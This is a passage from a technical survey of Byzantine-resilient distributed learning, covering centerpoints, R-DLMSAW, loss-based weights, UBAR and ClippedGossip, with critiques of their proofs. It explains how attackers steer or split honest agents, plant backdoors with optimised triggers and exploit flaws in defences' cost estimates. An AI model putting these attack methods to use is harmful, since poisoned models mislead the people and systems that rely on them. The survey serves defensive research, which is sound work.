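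The attacker can also keep the result moving forever. In an example by Sundaram and Gharesifard, five agents are all linked to each other and use $F=1$. Three honest agents have a minimiser at 0, a fourth honest agent has one at 9, and the fifth agent is compromised. The honest agents' joint optimum is 2.25. While the fifth agent copies the first three, they drop the fourth agent's value as the most extreme, and the whole network moves towards 0. If the fifth agent then sends a value above the fourth's, the others drop that value instead and use the fourth's, so the network moves up again. By switching back and forth, the attacker makes the honest agents swing between two values while they remain in agreement.

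Even without an attack, an algorithm with this guarantee can miss the true optimum, as the earlier impossibility theorem implies. Sundaram and Gharesifard describe a network in which three quarters of the agents form a fully linked core. Each agent in the outer quarter has links to three core agents that no other outer agent shares. No core agent has more than one outer neighbour, so the whole outer quarter could be compromised without breaking the bound $F=1$. Suppose all the agents are honest, the core's minimisers are at 0 and the outer agents' are at $b$. The true optimum is $b/4$, but any algorithm that guarantees a result within the honest interval must return 0, because the outer agents could send the same messages if they were lying.

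If all honest agents have the same minimiser, the interval shrinks to a single point and the attacker cannot steer the result. But Sundaram and Gharesifard call this case trivial, since each agent could find the answer from its own function. Real sensors observe the same true state but have noisy data, so their minimisers are related but not identical.

### Two dimensions

For a position on a map, the obvious extension is to filter the two coordinates separately. Each coordinate then stays within the range of the honest estimates, so the result stays inside the smallest box that contains them. It may still lie outside their convex hull, which can be much smaller than the box.

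Suppose an agent combines seven messages. The five honest ones are (0, 10), (2, 8), (6, 6), (8, 2) and (10, 0), and two compromised neighbours each send (0, 0). The coordinates of each honest message add up to at least 10, so the coordinates of any weighted average of the honest messages do too.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each coordinate. Sorted, the first coordinates and the second coordinates are both 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 8 and 10, so the median is (2, 2). Its coordinates add up to only 4, so it's well outside the honest hull even though five of the seven messages are honest.

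The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages. Here it lies at about (4.03, 4.03), closer to the honest hull but still outside it. *Resilient Distributed Diffusion for Multi-Robot Systems Using Centerpoint* (Li, Abbas and colleagues, 2020), from the group that developed the steering attack, shows the same failure for both medians with ten points, three of them compromised. The paper warns that in a diffusion network the error can build up, because each agent starts its next learning step from the wrong point.

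### Centerpoints

Li and colleagues instead propose using a centerpoint, which is another way to extend the median to several dimensions. For $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, a centerpoint is a point $p$ such that every closed half-space containing $p$ also contains at least $n/(d+1)$ of the points. A half-space is everything on one side of a straight cut (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and a closed half-space includes the cut. In one dimension, this requires at least half the points on each side, which gives the ordinary median. A classical theorem guarantees that every finite set of points has a centerpoint, though it need not be one of the points.

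In the seven-message example, (5, 5) is a centerpoint because any line through it has at least three messages on each side, counting those on the line. It also lies on the edge of the honest hull.

Li and colleagues prove that a centerpoint always lies in the honest hull if the number of compromised messages is at most

$$F\le\left\lceil\frac{n}{d+1}\right\rceil-1,$$

where $n$ includes the agent's own message. To see why, suppose a centerpoint $p$ lies outside the honest hull. Then a straight cut can separate the two, leaving $p$ in a half-space that contains no honest message. By definition, this half-space contains at least $\lceil n/(d+1)\rceil$ messages, so all of those must be compromised. But that is more than $F$, which is a contradiction.

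No rule can do better in general. Suppose the messages form three equal, tight clusters at the corners of a triangle in the plane, and any one cluster might be entirely compromised. Each side of the triangle could then be the honest hull, so a safe result would have to lie close to all three sides, and no point does. Abbas, Shabbir and colleagues (2020) prove in *Resilient Distributed Vector Consensus Using Centerpoint* that having more than $(d+1)F$ messages is both necessary and sufficient for computing a safe point.

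For an agent with 20 messages, the formula gives the following limits.

| Dimensions | Compromised messages tolerated out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 |
| 19 | 0 |

Past the limit on compromised messages, the protection can fail completely. *Interplay Between Resilience and Accuracy in Resilient Vector Consensus in Multi-Agent Networks* (2020) shows that compromised messages far from the honest ones can then create centerpoints arbitrarily far from the convex hull of the honest messages. In the plane, seven compromised messages out of 20 make this possible.

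### The robot experiment

Li and colleagues tested centerpoints on 20 simulated robots that moved towards a target at (4, 4) while estimating its position. The robots started in the unit square near the origin and could all communicate with each other. Six were compromised, the most that centerpoints can tolerate. These six stayed still and always sent (0, 0) as their estimates of both the target's position and the group's velocity.

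The experiment compared five methods: learning alone, plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and the centerpoint. Without an attack, all four cooperative methods reached the target and were more accurate than learning alone. With the attack, only the centerpoint method did. In a second simulation, run on a robotics testbed's simulator, the robots using either median stopped somewhere in the middle of the arena.

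The attackers sent a constant value, so the experiment doesn't test a steering attack. A valid guarantee would cover steering too, because it would apply to any messages. However, the paper's proof of convergence shows only that the largest honest error never grows, not that it disappears. For the sensors' linear model, the proof is easy to complete if there is no noise. Each learning step then brings every honest estimate closer to the true state by at least a fixed fraction. The honest messages and their convex hull therefore fit inside a smaller ball around that state each round. A centerpoint lies in that hull, so the largest error shrinks towards zero.

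Noise is a more serious problem. In one dimension, a centerpoint is a median. Suppose 20 fully linked agents take the median of all their messages, and six of them are compromised and send very large numbers. The honest agents start each round from the same estimate, so their messages differ only through the noise in their latest readings. This noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, which the learning step reduces to $\mu\sigma$. The six large numbers raise the median to about 0.56 standard deviations above the honest average, which shifts the estimate by $0.56\,\mu\sigma$ per round. The readings pull the estimate back by $\mu$ times its distance from the true state, so the two effects balance when the estimate is about $0.56\,\sigma$ too high.

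An agent learning alone with step size $\mu=0.01$ has a typical error of $0.07\,\sigma$, about an eighth of the cooperating agents' error. Reducing the step size doesn't help the cooperating agents, because $\mu$ cancels out of their error. Each new estimate stays within the hull of the honest messages, but the next round's messages start from that estimate, so the hull moves each round.

This contradicts the paper's claim that centerpoints always do better than learning alone. Li and colleagues support the claim with an error formula for fixed weights, but a centerpoint's weights depend on the noise in the messages and on what the attacker sends. Their simulation probably didn't reveal the problem because the robots' readings became more precise as the robots approached the target. With constant noise, staying in the honest hull isn't enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

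### The cost of more dimensions

An agent can compute a centerpoint of $n$ points in time proportional to $n$ in the plane and $n^2$ in three dimensions. In higher dimensions, the expected time grows like $n^{d-1}$. With 20 messages, this is 8,000 in four dimensions but 25.6 billion in nine, leaving out constant factors, and the agent must repeat the calculation every round. Faster approximate methods exist, but they tolerate fewer compromised messages. For dimensions above three, the number that Abbas and colleagues guarantee their method can tolerate grows only like $n/d^2$.

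This was still an improvement on an earlier approach, which splits the messages into $F+1$ groups whose convex hulls overlap. At least one group must contain only honest messages, so a point that lies in all the hulls is safe. The practical version needs $2^d$ messages per group, so an agent with 20 messages in the plane can tolerate four compromised ones instead of six.

*ImprovDML* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to agents that train a shared machine-learning model without a server. Each agent takes a learning step on its own data and adds random noise to protect the data's privacy. It then uses centerpoints or one of several related methods to compute a point in the convex hull of its honest neighbours' parameters, and averages that point with its own parameters. Liu and colleagues prove that training brings the agents close to a point where the slope of the honest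 agents' average loss is zero. The remaining error grows with the privacy noise and with the differences between the agents' data.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 simulated robots, one of them Byzantine, that had to sort points in a square into two classes. After 8,000 rounds, it was more accurate than PP-IOS, an earlier method that adds privacy noise and discards the models furthest from a baseline. They attribute the improvement to staying inside the honest hull, which methods like PP-IOS can leave.

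However, the hull guarantee doesn't cover this test. The neural network has two inputs, four hidden units and one output, so it has 17 parameters if each unit has the usual bias term. An agent would need at least 19 messages to tolerate even one Byzantine neighbour, but there were only 14 robots. The experiment shows that the method can work in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why. With a million parameters, each agent would need more than a million neighbours.

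### More than one true state

All these guarantees keep honest agents within the convex hull of honest values, which helps only if the hull is small and close to the right answer. The convergence argument for centerpoints relies on every honest estimate moving towards the same state. In a multi-task network, the estimates move towards different states, so no shrinking ball can contain them all.

In the two-target simulation of the steering attack, the attacker's chosen state was exactly halfway between the two true states, so it lay in their convex hull. A network could therefore meet the hull condition in every round and still end up in the state the attacker chose.

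A filter can also harm a multi-task network when nobody attacks it. Suppose an agent and three of its neighbours have a true state of 0.1, while its other five neighbours have a true state of 0.9. The estimates have settled, with two of the same-task neighbours slightly below the agent's own estimate and one slightly above. With $F=2$, the agent drops two of the five values near 0.9 and the two values just below its own. The remaining values average 0.58, compared with 0.54 without a filter, so discarding messages has moved the agent further from its true state.

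Centerpoints don't solve this either. If an agent in the plane combines four messages at one target with five at the other, every point on the line segment between the targets is a centerpoint. The agent could first exclude neighbours with other targets, but it doesn't know which those are. Adaptive weights distinguish them by closeness, which the attacker can imitate.

### When the false message is the closest one

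Abbas and colleagues note that sorting vectors by distance doesn't identify the extreme ones. A filter that does this works particularly badly against the steering attack, because the attacker's first message, only about 0.001 from a settled victim's estimate, is usually much closer than the honest ones. If the victim drops the $F$ most distant messages, it drops honest ones and keeps the false one. A stricter threshold makes this worse. The rank filter has a similar problem in each coordinate, because a value next to the agent's own is rarely among the extremes.

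Getting messages past the filter isn't enough to control a victim, because the attacker's influence also depends on the weights. Suppose a victim keeps ten messages with equal weights: its own, the attacker's, and eight from honest neighbours that have settled at the true state. The attacker moves the victim only about 0.0001 from the true state, because the honest neighbours keep pulling it back. If the attacker can also steer all the honest neighbours, they all drift together, but only about 0.012 from the true state, or 2% of the way to the state the attacker chose. To move them further, the attacker would have to send more distant messages, which the filter is designed to catch.

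Discarding outliers can contain this attack in a network with one true state and equal weights. A multi-task network can't use equal weights, because they would mix the targets. If its agents discard the most distant messages and then weight the rest by closeness, the steering attack works as before, with fewer honest neighbours to resist it.

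## Can an agent use its own data to check its neighbours' messages?

Adaptive weights and outlier filters compare messages with each other or with the agent's current estimate, and an attacker can influence both. It can't change the agent's own readings. An agent can therefore test each message by how well it predicts what the agent has measured. For the linear sensor model with measurement directions that vary evenly, the average squared prediction error of a message $\psi$ is

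$$J_k(\psi)=\sigma^2+\|\psi-w_k^o\|^2 .$$

This cost doesn't depend on the agent's current estimate, so an attacker gains nothing by keeping a message close to that estimate. Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos, who published the steering attack, built two defences on this idea.

### Trying every way to discard F messages

The first defence, R-DLMSAW, comes from the same article as the attack. The designer again must choose a bound $F$ on the number of compromised neighbours. In each round, the agent considers every set of $F$ messages it could discard, estimates the loss from averaging the rest, and discards the set that gives the lowest loss. It then averages the remaining messages with the usual distance-based weights. If $F$ is at least the size of the neighbourhood, the agent learns alone.

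To compare the options, the agent computes the mean squared error of each message on its latest 100 readings. It then combines these costs with the squares of the weights:

$$\text{estimated cost}=\sum_{l}a_{lk}^2\,J_k(\psi_l),$$

where the sum covers only the messages that remain and their weights add up to 1.

The search soon takes a lot of computation. An agent with ten neighbours and $F=3$ has to compare 120 sets every round, and one with 20 neighbours and $F=6$ has to compare 38,760. The published algorithm also counts the agent as a member of its own neighbourhood, which raises the first figure from 120 to 165 and allows an agent to discard its own message.

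Li and colleagues tested R-DLMSAW on the network they had used for the steering attack, where no honest agent had more than one compromised neighbour. With $F=1$, the honest agents cut every link to the compromised nodes and found their own targets. With $F=5$, they were equally safe from the attack but discarded so many honest messages that their mean-square deviation (MSD) was almost the same as under non-cooperative learning.

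Against the weak attacker, which has to guess its victims' estimates, some agents kept links to a few compromised nodes with $F=1$. Those nodes had sent messages with a lower cost than some honest neighbour's, and these agents still reached their true states. The network's MSD was between those of non-cooperative learning and an unattacked cooperative network.

### The price of a large F

The loss of accuracy with a large $F$ follows from the formula for cooperation. Suppose $N$ agents share a target and have the same noise variance $\sigma^2$, and that discarding messages splits their network into $n$ separate parts. A part with $s_j$ agents has an MSD of about $\mu M\sigma^2/(2s_j)$. The average over all the agents is

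$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j\cdot\frac{\mu M\sigma^2}{2s_j}=n\cdot\frac{\mu M\sigma^2}{2N}.$$

The sizes cancel, so splitting the network into $n$ parts multiplies its MSD by $n$. With the simulation's settings, the MSD of a hundred agents with one target would rise from 0.0000175 to 0.000175 if they split into ten parts. If they split into a hundred, each agent would learn alone and the MSD would be 0.00175.

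The average MSD does not show how losses are distributed among agents. Ten groups of ten agents have the same overall MSD as nine isolated agents and one group of 91. But in the second case, the isolated agents lose the whole benefit of cooperation while the others lose almost none of it.

In a multi-task network, a small $F$ may do little harm to learning, because agents can discard neighbours with other targets, whose weights are already close to zero. Li and colleagues suggest finding the right $F$ by trial. The agent first learns alone and records its cost, then cooperates with $F=0$ and raises $F$ by one for as long as its cost is higher than when it learned alone. A compromised node can defeat this procedure by behaving honestly until the trial is over.

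### Gaps in the proof

Li and colleagues state that R-DLMSAW resists any message falsification as long as no honest agent has more than $F$ compromised neighbours. They argue that an agent keeps a false message only if that message has a lower cost than some honest one, and that such a message does no harm. They add that the attacker has no reason to send one, because it wants to make the victim's cost as large as possible.

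Part of this argument is sound. If the agent knew the true cost of each option, its choice would predict at least as well as an average of honest messages, because one option is to discard all its compromised neighbours. But the agent has to estimate the costs, and the formula it uses contains an error.

The formula omits the terms for pairs of messages that come from squaring a weighted average. Omitting them would be correct if the prediction errors of different messages were independent with mean zero. They aren't independent, because the agent tests every message on the same readings, so each error contains the same measurement noise. Suppose an agent receives ten perfect messages and weights them equally. Their average is also perfect, so its true cost is the variance of the noise in the agent's own sensor, which is 0.175 in the two-target simulation. The formula gives 0.0175, ten times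 too small, because it treats the shared noise as independent between messages.

The formula therefore gives lower estimated costs to options with even weights, which happens to help against the published attack. For example, a settled victim might have eight honest neighbours and one steering node, whose message has 27 times the weight of each of the others. With $F=1$, the estimated cost is 0.019 if the victim discards the steering message and 0.105 if it discards an honest one. The true costs differ by only a few millionths, far too little to measure with 100 readings. R-DLMSAW discards the steering message because its weight is too large, not because the data contradict it. This probably explains much of the defence's success in the simulation.

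An attacker that knows this can send messages that are no closer to the victim's estimate than the victim's own messages, so that both get the same weight. Suppose the attacker has already moved the victim's estimate 0.1 from its true state, and the victim's only honest neighbour is exactly right. The victim then gives this neighbour only 0.4% of the weight it gives itself, because their estimates are 0.1 apart.

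| Message discarded | Estimated cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| The steering message | 0.184 | 0.185 |
| The honest message | 0.093 | 0.185 |

R-DLMSAW discards the honest message, and the attacker continues to steer the victim. The calculation uses averages and starts with a victim that has already moved, which is hard for an attacker to achieve when the victim has many honest neighbours. Li and colleagues' simulations don't include this kind of attacker.

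Even if the formula were corrected, noise in the readings would also be a problem. When an agent compares its true state with a false estimate a distance $\delta$ away, using the same $n$ readings for both, most of the measurement noise cancels. The false estimate's cost is higher by $\delta^2$ on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of about $2\sigma\delta/\sqrt n$. With 100 readings, this mean and standard deviation are equal at $\delta=0.084$, where the false estimate still has the lower cost about one time in six. At $\delta=0.001$, the distance of the first steering message, it has the lower cost almost half the time.

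A correct check could stop the attacker well short of (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.566 from the victim's true state. But it couldn't protect the gain from cooperation, which can reduce an agent's typical error from 0.04 to 0.004. Detecting a shift of 0.004 as reliably as one of 0.084 would take about 44,000 readings, and a moving target would have changed position by then.

### Weights based on loss

The second defence needs neither the search nor a value for $F$. *Byzantine Resilient Distributed Multi-Task Learning* (Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos, 2021) replaces the distance in the adaptive weights with the loss, which is the error of a neighbour's model on the agent's own data. For the sensors, the loss is the squared prediction error, and for a classifier it measures how badly the model predicts the labels.

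The derivation starts from the same goal as the distance-based weights, to bring the average as close as possible to the true state $w_k^o$. Li and colleagues approximate the squared error of the average by $\sum_l a_{lk}^2\|\psi_l-w_k^o\|^2$, again without the terms for pairs. The agent can't measure these distances. But if its expected loss $r_k$ curves upwards at a rate of at least $m$ in every direction, the loss limits the distance:

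$$\|\psi_l-w_k^o\|^2\le\frac{2}{m}\,\big[r_k(\psi_l)-r_k(w_k^o)\big].$$

A message with a small loss must therefore be close to the true state. Li and colleagues treat the loss at the true state as zero and minimise $\sum_l a_{lk}^2\,r_k(\psi_l)$, with weights that add up to 1. At the minimum, $a_{lk}\,r_k(\psi_l)$ is the same for every message, which gives

$$a_{lk}=\frac{1/r_k(\psi_l)}{\sum_{p}1/r_k(\psi_p)}.$$

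These weights alone separate the tasks poorly, because a noisy sensor's loss isn't zero even at the true state. In the two-target example, a message at the agent's own target has a loss of 0.175, and one at the other target has a loss of 1.455. If the agent received only these two messages, it would give the wrong one 11% of the weight.

Li and colleagues therefore add a rejection rule. The agent gives zero weight to every neighbour whose loss exceeds that of the agent's own intermediate estimate, and applies the formula to the rest. An agent with ten neighbours needs only eleven loss calculations per round.

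Their theorem covers any number of Byzantine neighbours, even if all of them are Byzantine. With a suitable fixed step size, the agent's expected excess loss eventually satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,[\,r_k(w_k)-r_k(w_k^o)\,]\le\frac{\mu L g^2}{2m},$$

where $L$ is the largest curvature of the loss and $g^2$ measures the noise in a single learning step. An agent that learns alone has the same bound.

For a convex loss, the loss of an average is never higher than the average of the losses. The agent accepts only messages whose loss is no higher than its own, so averaging can't leave it worse off than its own learning step did. This holds for any weights on the accepted messages, so the protection comes entirely from the rejection rule. The weights affect only how much the agent gains from honest neighbours, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain.

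For a sensor that measures all directions equally, the rule would accept only messages at least as close to the true state as the agent's own. An attacker could choose any message within that distance, but it couldn't push the agent further from the true state.

### Three experiments with random messages

Li and colleagues compared the loss-based rule with non-cooperative learning, equal weights and distance-based weights on three problems.

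- In the first, 100 sensors located four targets without knowing which neighbours shared their target.
- In the second, 30 agents each learned to recognise one person's activities, such as walking or sitting, from 561 measurements derived from phone sensors. Ten randomly chosen agents received only about a tenth as much data as the others in each pass through the data.
- In the third, ten agents trained neural networks to recognise digits. Five had handwritten digits and five had computer-generated ones on random backgrounds, with between 200 and 2,000 training images per agent.

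The loss-based rule had the lowest average loss in all three experiments, with and without Byzantine agents, and its classifiers had the highest accuracy. Agents with little data gained the most from cooperation. When 29 of the 30 activity-recognition agents were Byzantine, the honest agent did as well as if it had learned alone. The same was true of the digit agents when only one in each group was honest. The neural network results suggest that the rule can also work when the loss isn't convex, which the theorem doesn't cover.

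However, the Byzantine agents in these experiments sent random values. In the localisation problem, both coordinates of each false message lay between 15 and 16, near the middle of the four targets and more than 5.9 units from each of them. In the other two problems, the Byzantine agents sent models whose parameters were all random numbers between 0 and 0.1. These models were untrained, so almost any test on real data should expose them. None of the experiments included the steering attack, although the paper cites it as the reason for abandoning distance-based weights.

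A steering attack would test a part of the method that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem assumes the agent knows the exact expected loss of each current message, but the algorithm uses a running average of each neighbour's losses, in which the newest message counts for only 5% or 10%. This average matches the expected loss in the long run if the neighbour's messages settle down, but an attacker's messages may never do so.

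Suppose the newest loss counts for 5% of the average, and a compromised node has sent accurate estimates until its average loss is 0.02 lower than the agent's own. If it then sends a message 0.6 away from the true state, the squared error of 0.36 raises its average loss by only 0.018. Its average is still lower than the agent's, so the agent accepts the message and gives it roughly half the weight, which moves the agent's estimate by about 0.3 in one round. A check of the current message alone would probably have rejected it. The attacker can't repeat this at once because its average loss is no longer much lower than the agent's, and it can regain a large advantage only if the agent has recently been inaccurate.

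### Scarce and one-sided data

The rejection rule compares each message with the agent's own loss, so a less accurate agent accepts worse models. For example, an agent with 200 training images will accept some models that one with 2,000 would reject. This is reasonable when neighbours are honest, because even a mediocre model may help. But it also lets an attacker send the worst models to the least accurate agents, which most need their neighbours' help.

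Noise can also make an agent reject honest neighbours. If a neighbour is exactly as accurate as the agent, its measured loss will be higher than the agent's about half the time, and the agent will then reject it. Short running averages make this worse. A running average that gives the newest loss a weight of 10%, as in the localisation experiment, is about as noisy as a plain average of 19 readings.

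More data solve these problems only if they can reveal the error. Suppose a fixed sensor measures its distance to a leak 10 metres to the east. The linear model predicts distance along the measured direction, so an estimate 1 metre north of the leak gives the same predicted distance as the correct one. The sensor could take a thousand such readings without detecting the error. In Li and colleagues' localisation experiment, each sensor also stays in place and always measures towards its target. Only the noise in its direction readings gives it some information about sideways errors. An attacker could therefore push the sensor's estimate sideways with little risk that the sensor would reject the false messages.

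The theorem allows for this through $m$, the curvature in the least informative direction. As $m$ approaches zero, the bound on the error grows without limit. In the earlier simulation of R-DLMSAW, the measurement directions were random, so the readings covered every direction equally.

A second sensor north of the leak would easily detect the sideways error, which is why the first sensor needs its help. The first sensor is least able to check a message against its own data when it contains something new.

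Honest neighbours can also fail the check because their data differ. For example, two hospitals may train the same kind of model on different patients, and each model may do worse on the other hospital's data. In a multi-task network, the rule is meant to reject neighbours with different tasks. But if the agents want one model that works for everyone, rejecting neighbours whose data differ stops them from learning about cases they haven't seen.

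### Checks under adaptive attack

*Screen Before You Fetch* (2025) describes filtering by similarity as the dominant approach in decentralised learning, so checks based on loss are less common there. Networks with a central server have the advantage that the server may hold trusted data. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) use such data to cluster participants by loss. Their method needs only one honest participant, and they tested it against false labels, reversed signs and random noise. In *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) combine a trial function with trust scores and report that their method works even when most participants are Byzantine.

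Without a server, an agent has to use its own data to check messages. *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces UBAR, a two-stage method for decentralised networks. The agent first selects the neighbours whose models are closest to its own, a test that a steering message would easily pass. It then runs the selected models on its latest training sample and averages those whose loss is no higher than that of its own model.

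Unlike the rule from Li and colleagues, UBAR always accepts at least one neighbour's model. If none passes the second stage, the agent uses the one with the lowest loss, even though the agent's own model did better. If all the selected neighbours are Byzantine, the agent therefore uses a Byzantine neighbour's model in every round.

Guo and colleagues tested UBAR with 30 honest agents against random models, models with reversed signs, and an attack that hides false models among honest ones. UBAR learned correctly in every case, even when half the network was Byzantine. But all the agents drew their data from the same distribution, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that malicious neighbours are hard to tell from honest ones when agents' data come from different distributions.

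*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested UBAR and twelve other defences under harder conditions. Each network had 20 agents with ten neighbours each, and 15% of the agents were malicious and planted backdoors. The Neurotoxin attack uses a fixed trigger (the pattern that sets off the backdoor), while the A3FL and IBA attacks optimise their triggers to get past filters. The table gives UBAR's highest backdoor success rate and lowest accuracy among honest agents on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images.

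| Data set and attack | Backdoor success: similar data | Backdoor success: different data | Lowest accuracy: similar data | Lowest accuracy: different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin | 12.8% | 22.6% | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-10, A3FL | 79.9% | 81.9% | 81.3% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, IBA | 72.3% | 80.7% | 81.9% | 71.0% |
| GTSRB, Neurotoxin | 5.3% | 7.3% | 92.9% | 79.5% |
| GTSRB, A3FL | 4.8% | 26.1% | 94.0% | 82.5% |
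| GTSRB, IBA | 4.6% | 40.2% | 93.3% | 83.0% |

On CIFAR-10, UBAR stops the fixed trigger but not the optimised triggers, even when all the agents have similar data. A backdoored model still classifies ordinary images correctly, so its loss on clean data gives little sign of the attack. This is another case of the sideways error, in a model with millions of directions instead of two. No other defence stopped IBA on CIFAR-10 either, and its lowest success rate against any of them was 67.7%.

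When the agents had different data, UBAR also had the lowest accuracy of all thirteen defences in each of the six tests. Bouchiha and colleagues found the same problem with phone-sensor data, where UBAR rejected so many honest neighbours that one agent's accuracy fell to 76%. But UBAR was one of only two defences that suppressed Neurotoxin on all six network structures they tried with those data.

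These tests represent a capable attacker better than random messages do, but they don't show how a loss check would handle steering. A backdoor leaves the model's ordinary behaviour intact, whereas steering gives a sensor a wrong estimate that its own readings may contradict. A3FL and IBA were also designed for networks with a server, and not specifically to defeat UBAR's loss test.

An agent can also search directly for a backdoor in a neighbour's model. In *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026), each agent looks for a small change to an image that makes a received model choose a particular class. On its own, this check keeps backdoor success low but badly damages accuracy when agents have different data. A neighbour that has mostly seen pictures of cats sends a model that leans towards "cat", which can look like a backdoor.

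In Biswas and colleagues' solution, an agent compares its results with those of the sender's other neighbours. If the backdoor is real, several agents should find similar triggers, while false alarms should produce unrelated ones. This reduced backdoor success from over 70% to below 7% and kept accuracy within five percentage points of a defence that knew who the attackers were. The method needs enough honest neighbours to confirm each finding, because compromised ones can lie about what they found. *SLVR* (2025), a server-based method in which participants check each other's models, faces the same problem, and its experiments allow malicious participants to report any score.

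## Does limiting the pull of each message work in sparse networks?

Outlier filters and loss checks either accept or reject each message, so they can cut an honest agent off from the neighbours whose data differ most from its own. ClippedGossip, proposed by He and colleagues, keeps every message but limits how far each one can move the agent, so information can cross a network in which two groups share only one link. It also bounds the effect of a steering attack, but the bound is low only if the attacker's weight is fixed and the limit on each message is very tight.

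### Shortening long differences

Each agent computes the difference between every message it receives and its own estimate. If a difference is longer than a radius $\tau_k$, the agent shortens it to that length and keeps its direction. It then averages as usual:

$$x_k(i+1)=x_k(i)+\sum_{l\in\mathcal N_k}a_{lk}\,\mathrm{Clip}\big(x_l(i)-x_k(i),\,\tau_k\big),\qquad \mathrm{Clip}(z,\tau)=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\|z\|}\Big)\,z .$$

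In the earlier example, an agent at 10 receives 9, 11 and 12 from honest neighbours and a false 28, and gives each value, including its own, a weight of one fifth. The messages differ from the agent's value by −1, 1, 2 and 18. With a radius of 2, the agent reduces the 18 to 2 and moves to 10.8 instead of 14. The honest messages alone would have moved it to 10.4, so the false message adds 0.4, and would add the same amount if it were 28 million.

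Lie He and colleagues show the advantage of clipping over filters in a network without attackers. The network had two groups of ten agents, with every agent linked to all the others in its group and a single link between the groups. One group had images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. With a trimmed mean, the geometric median or UBAR, the first group reached only 50% accuracy, because its agents treated the one message from the other group as an outlier. With ClippedGossip, the agents learned about as well as with plain averaging.

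### How much weight an attacker may hold

The guarantee for ClippedGossip depends on $\delta_{\max}$, the largest total weight that any honest agent gives to compromised neighbours, and on the spectral gap $\gamma$ of the honest part of the network. If the honest agents averaged only among themselves, each round would multiply their distance from their mean by at most $1-\gamma$. The gap is 0 if the honest agents are disconnected and 1 if they are all linked with equal weights. It is one third for the row of three sensors with Metropolis weights.

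Let $\rho^2$ be the honest agents' average squared distance from their mean. He and colleagues prove that after one round, with a suitable radius, their average squared distance from that same point is at most

$$\big(1-\gamma+c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}\big)^2\rho^2 ,$$

where $c$ is a constant. Averaging brings the agents closer by a share $\gamma$, and the attack can undo a share $c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}$. Their mean also moves, by up to $c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}\,\rho$.

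The proof gives $c=\sqrt{32}$, so it guarantees progress only if $\delta_{\max}<\gamma^2/32$. This limit is 3.1% of the weight when all honest agents are linked, and 0.35% in the row of three. With a spectral gap of 0.35, the limit is 0.4%, yet He and colleagues conclude that ClippedGossip is provably robust at that gap with attackers at 10%. Their conclusion would be true if $c$ were about 1.

The ClippedGossip experiments also lie far outside the range covered by the proof. One network had ten honest agents, two compromised ones and a spectral gap of 0.084, for which the theorem holds only if compromised neighbours get no more than about 0.02% of the weight. An honest agent with two honest neighbours and one compromised neighbour gives the compromised one about a quarter. ClippedGossip still did better than the trimmed mean and the geometric median against every attack tested. Either the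 proof is very pessimistic or the attacks were far from the worst possible. Later work suggests that the proof's pessimism explains much of the difference between the theorem and the results.

### Two worlds that look the same

A proof by He and colleagues, using two situations that part of the network can't tell apart, shows that any algorithm's performance must depend to some extent on the network's connectivity.

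Cluster A contains $n$ honest agents, all linked to each other and all holding 0. Cluster B also contains $n$ honest agents. A has one link to B and one to a compromised node, which also has a link to B.

- In one world, every agent in B holds 0. The compromised node pretends to belong to another cluster just like B, whose agents all hold 1. The correct average is 0.
- In the other world, every agent in B holds 1, and the compromised node's imaginary cluster holds 0. The correct average is 0.5.

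In both worlds, A is linked to one cluster at 0 and another at 1. Its agents can't tell which cluster is real, so they must give the same answer in both worlds. An answer of 0.25 is off by 0.25 in each world, and any other answer is further off in one of them. With 50 agents in each cluster, the compromised node needs only 2 of the network's 2,453 links.

The proof requires the compromised node to impersonate a whole cluster, so it doesn't apply if the agents in A have a reliable list of members. The proof therefore depends on fake identities, which He and colleagues describe as a separate problem.

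### Keeping honest agents apart

The same paper introduces the dissensus attack, which tries to stop honest agents from agreeing. The compromised neighbours of agent $k$ cancel the pull of its honest neighbours. If their total weight is $a$, they all send

$$x_k-\frac{\varepsilon}{a}\sum_{l\ \text{honest}}a_{lk}\,(x_l-x_k).$$

In the example, the honest neighbours would move the agent from 10 to 10.4. With $\varepsilon=1$, the compromised neighbour sends 8 and the agent stays at 10. With $\varepsilon=1.5$, it sends 7 and the agent moves to 9.8, away from its honest neighbours. A radius of 2 leaves the message of 8 unchanged.

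A dissensus attack, unlike a steering attack, doesn't push agents toward a chosen target. Where the agents end up depends on where they started and on which links hold the network together. In a fully linked network with equal weights, the false pulls on different agents cancel, and the mean of the honest agents stays correct. In a sensor network, dissensus with $\varepsilon=1$ leaves each sensor in effect learning alone, while a steered sensor does far worse than that.

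He and colleagues tested the attack on four honest agents in a row, two at 0 and two at 200, with a compromised agent next to each of the middle two. ClippedGossip's final error grew almost in proportion to $\delta_{\max}/\gamma^2$. The median and the trimmed mean had large errors even when the attackers had little weight. In a learning task with 11 honest agents in two clusters, accuracy fell as the attackers gained weight. Eventually the average of all the honest models did worse than the average within either cluster, so the attack had effectively split the network.

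### A radius that agents can compute

The theorem's radius has a practical defect. It is

$$\tau_k=\sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta_k}\sum_{l\ \text{honest}}a_{lk}\,\|x_l-x_k\|^2},$$

where $\delta_k$ is the weight that agent $k$ gives to compromised neighbours. An agent that could calculate this would already know which neighbours are honest. In their 2024 paper, Gaucher and colleagues object to this and note that the experiments used a rule of thumb with no proof behind it.

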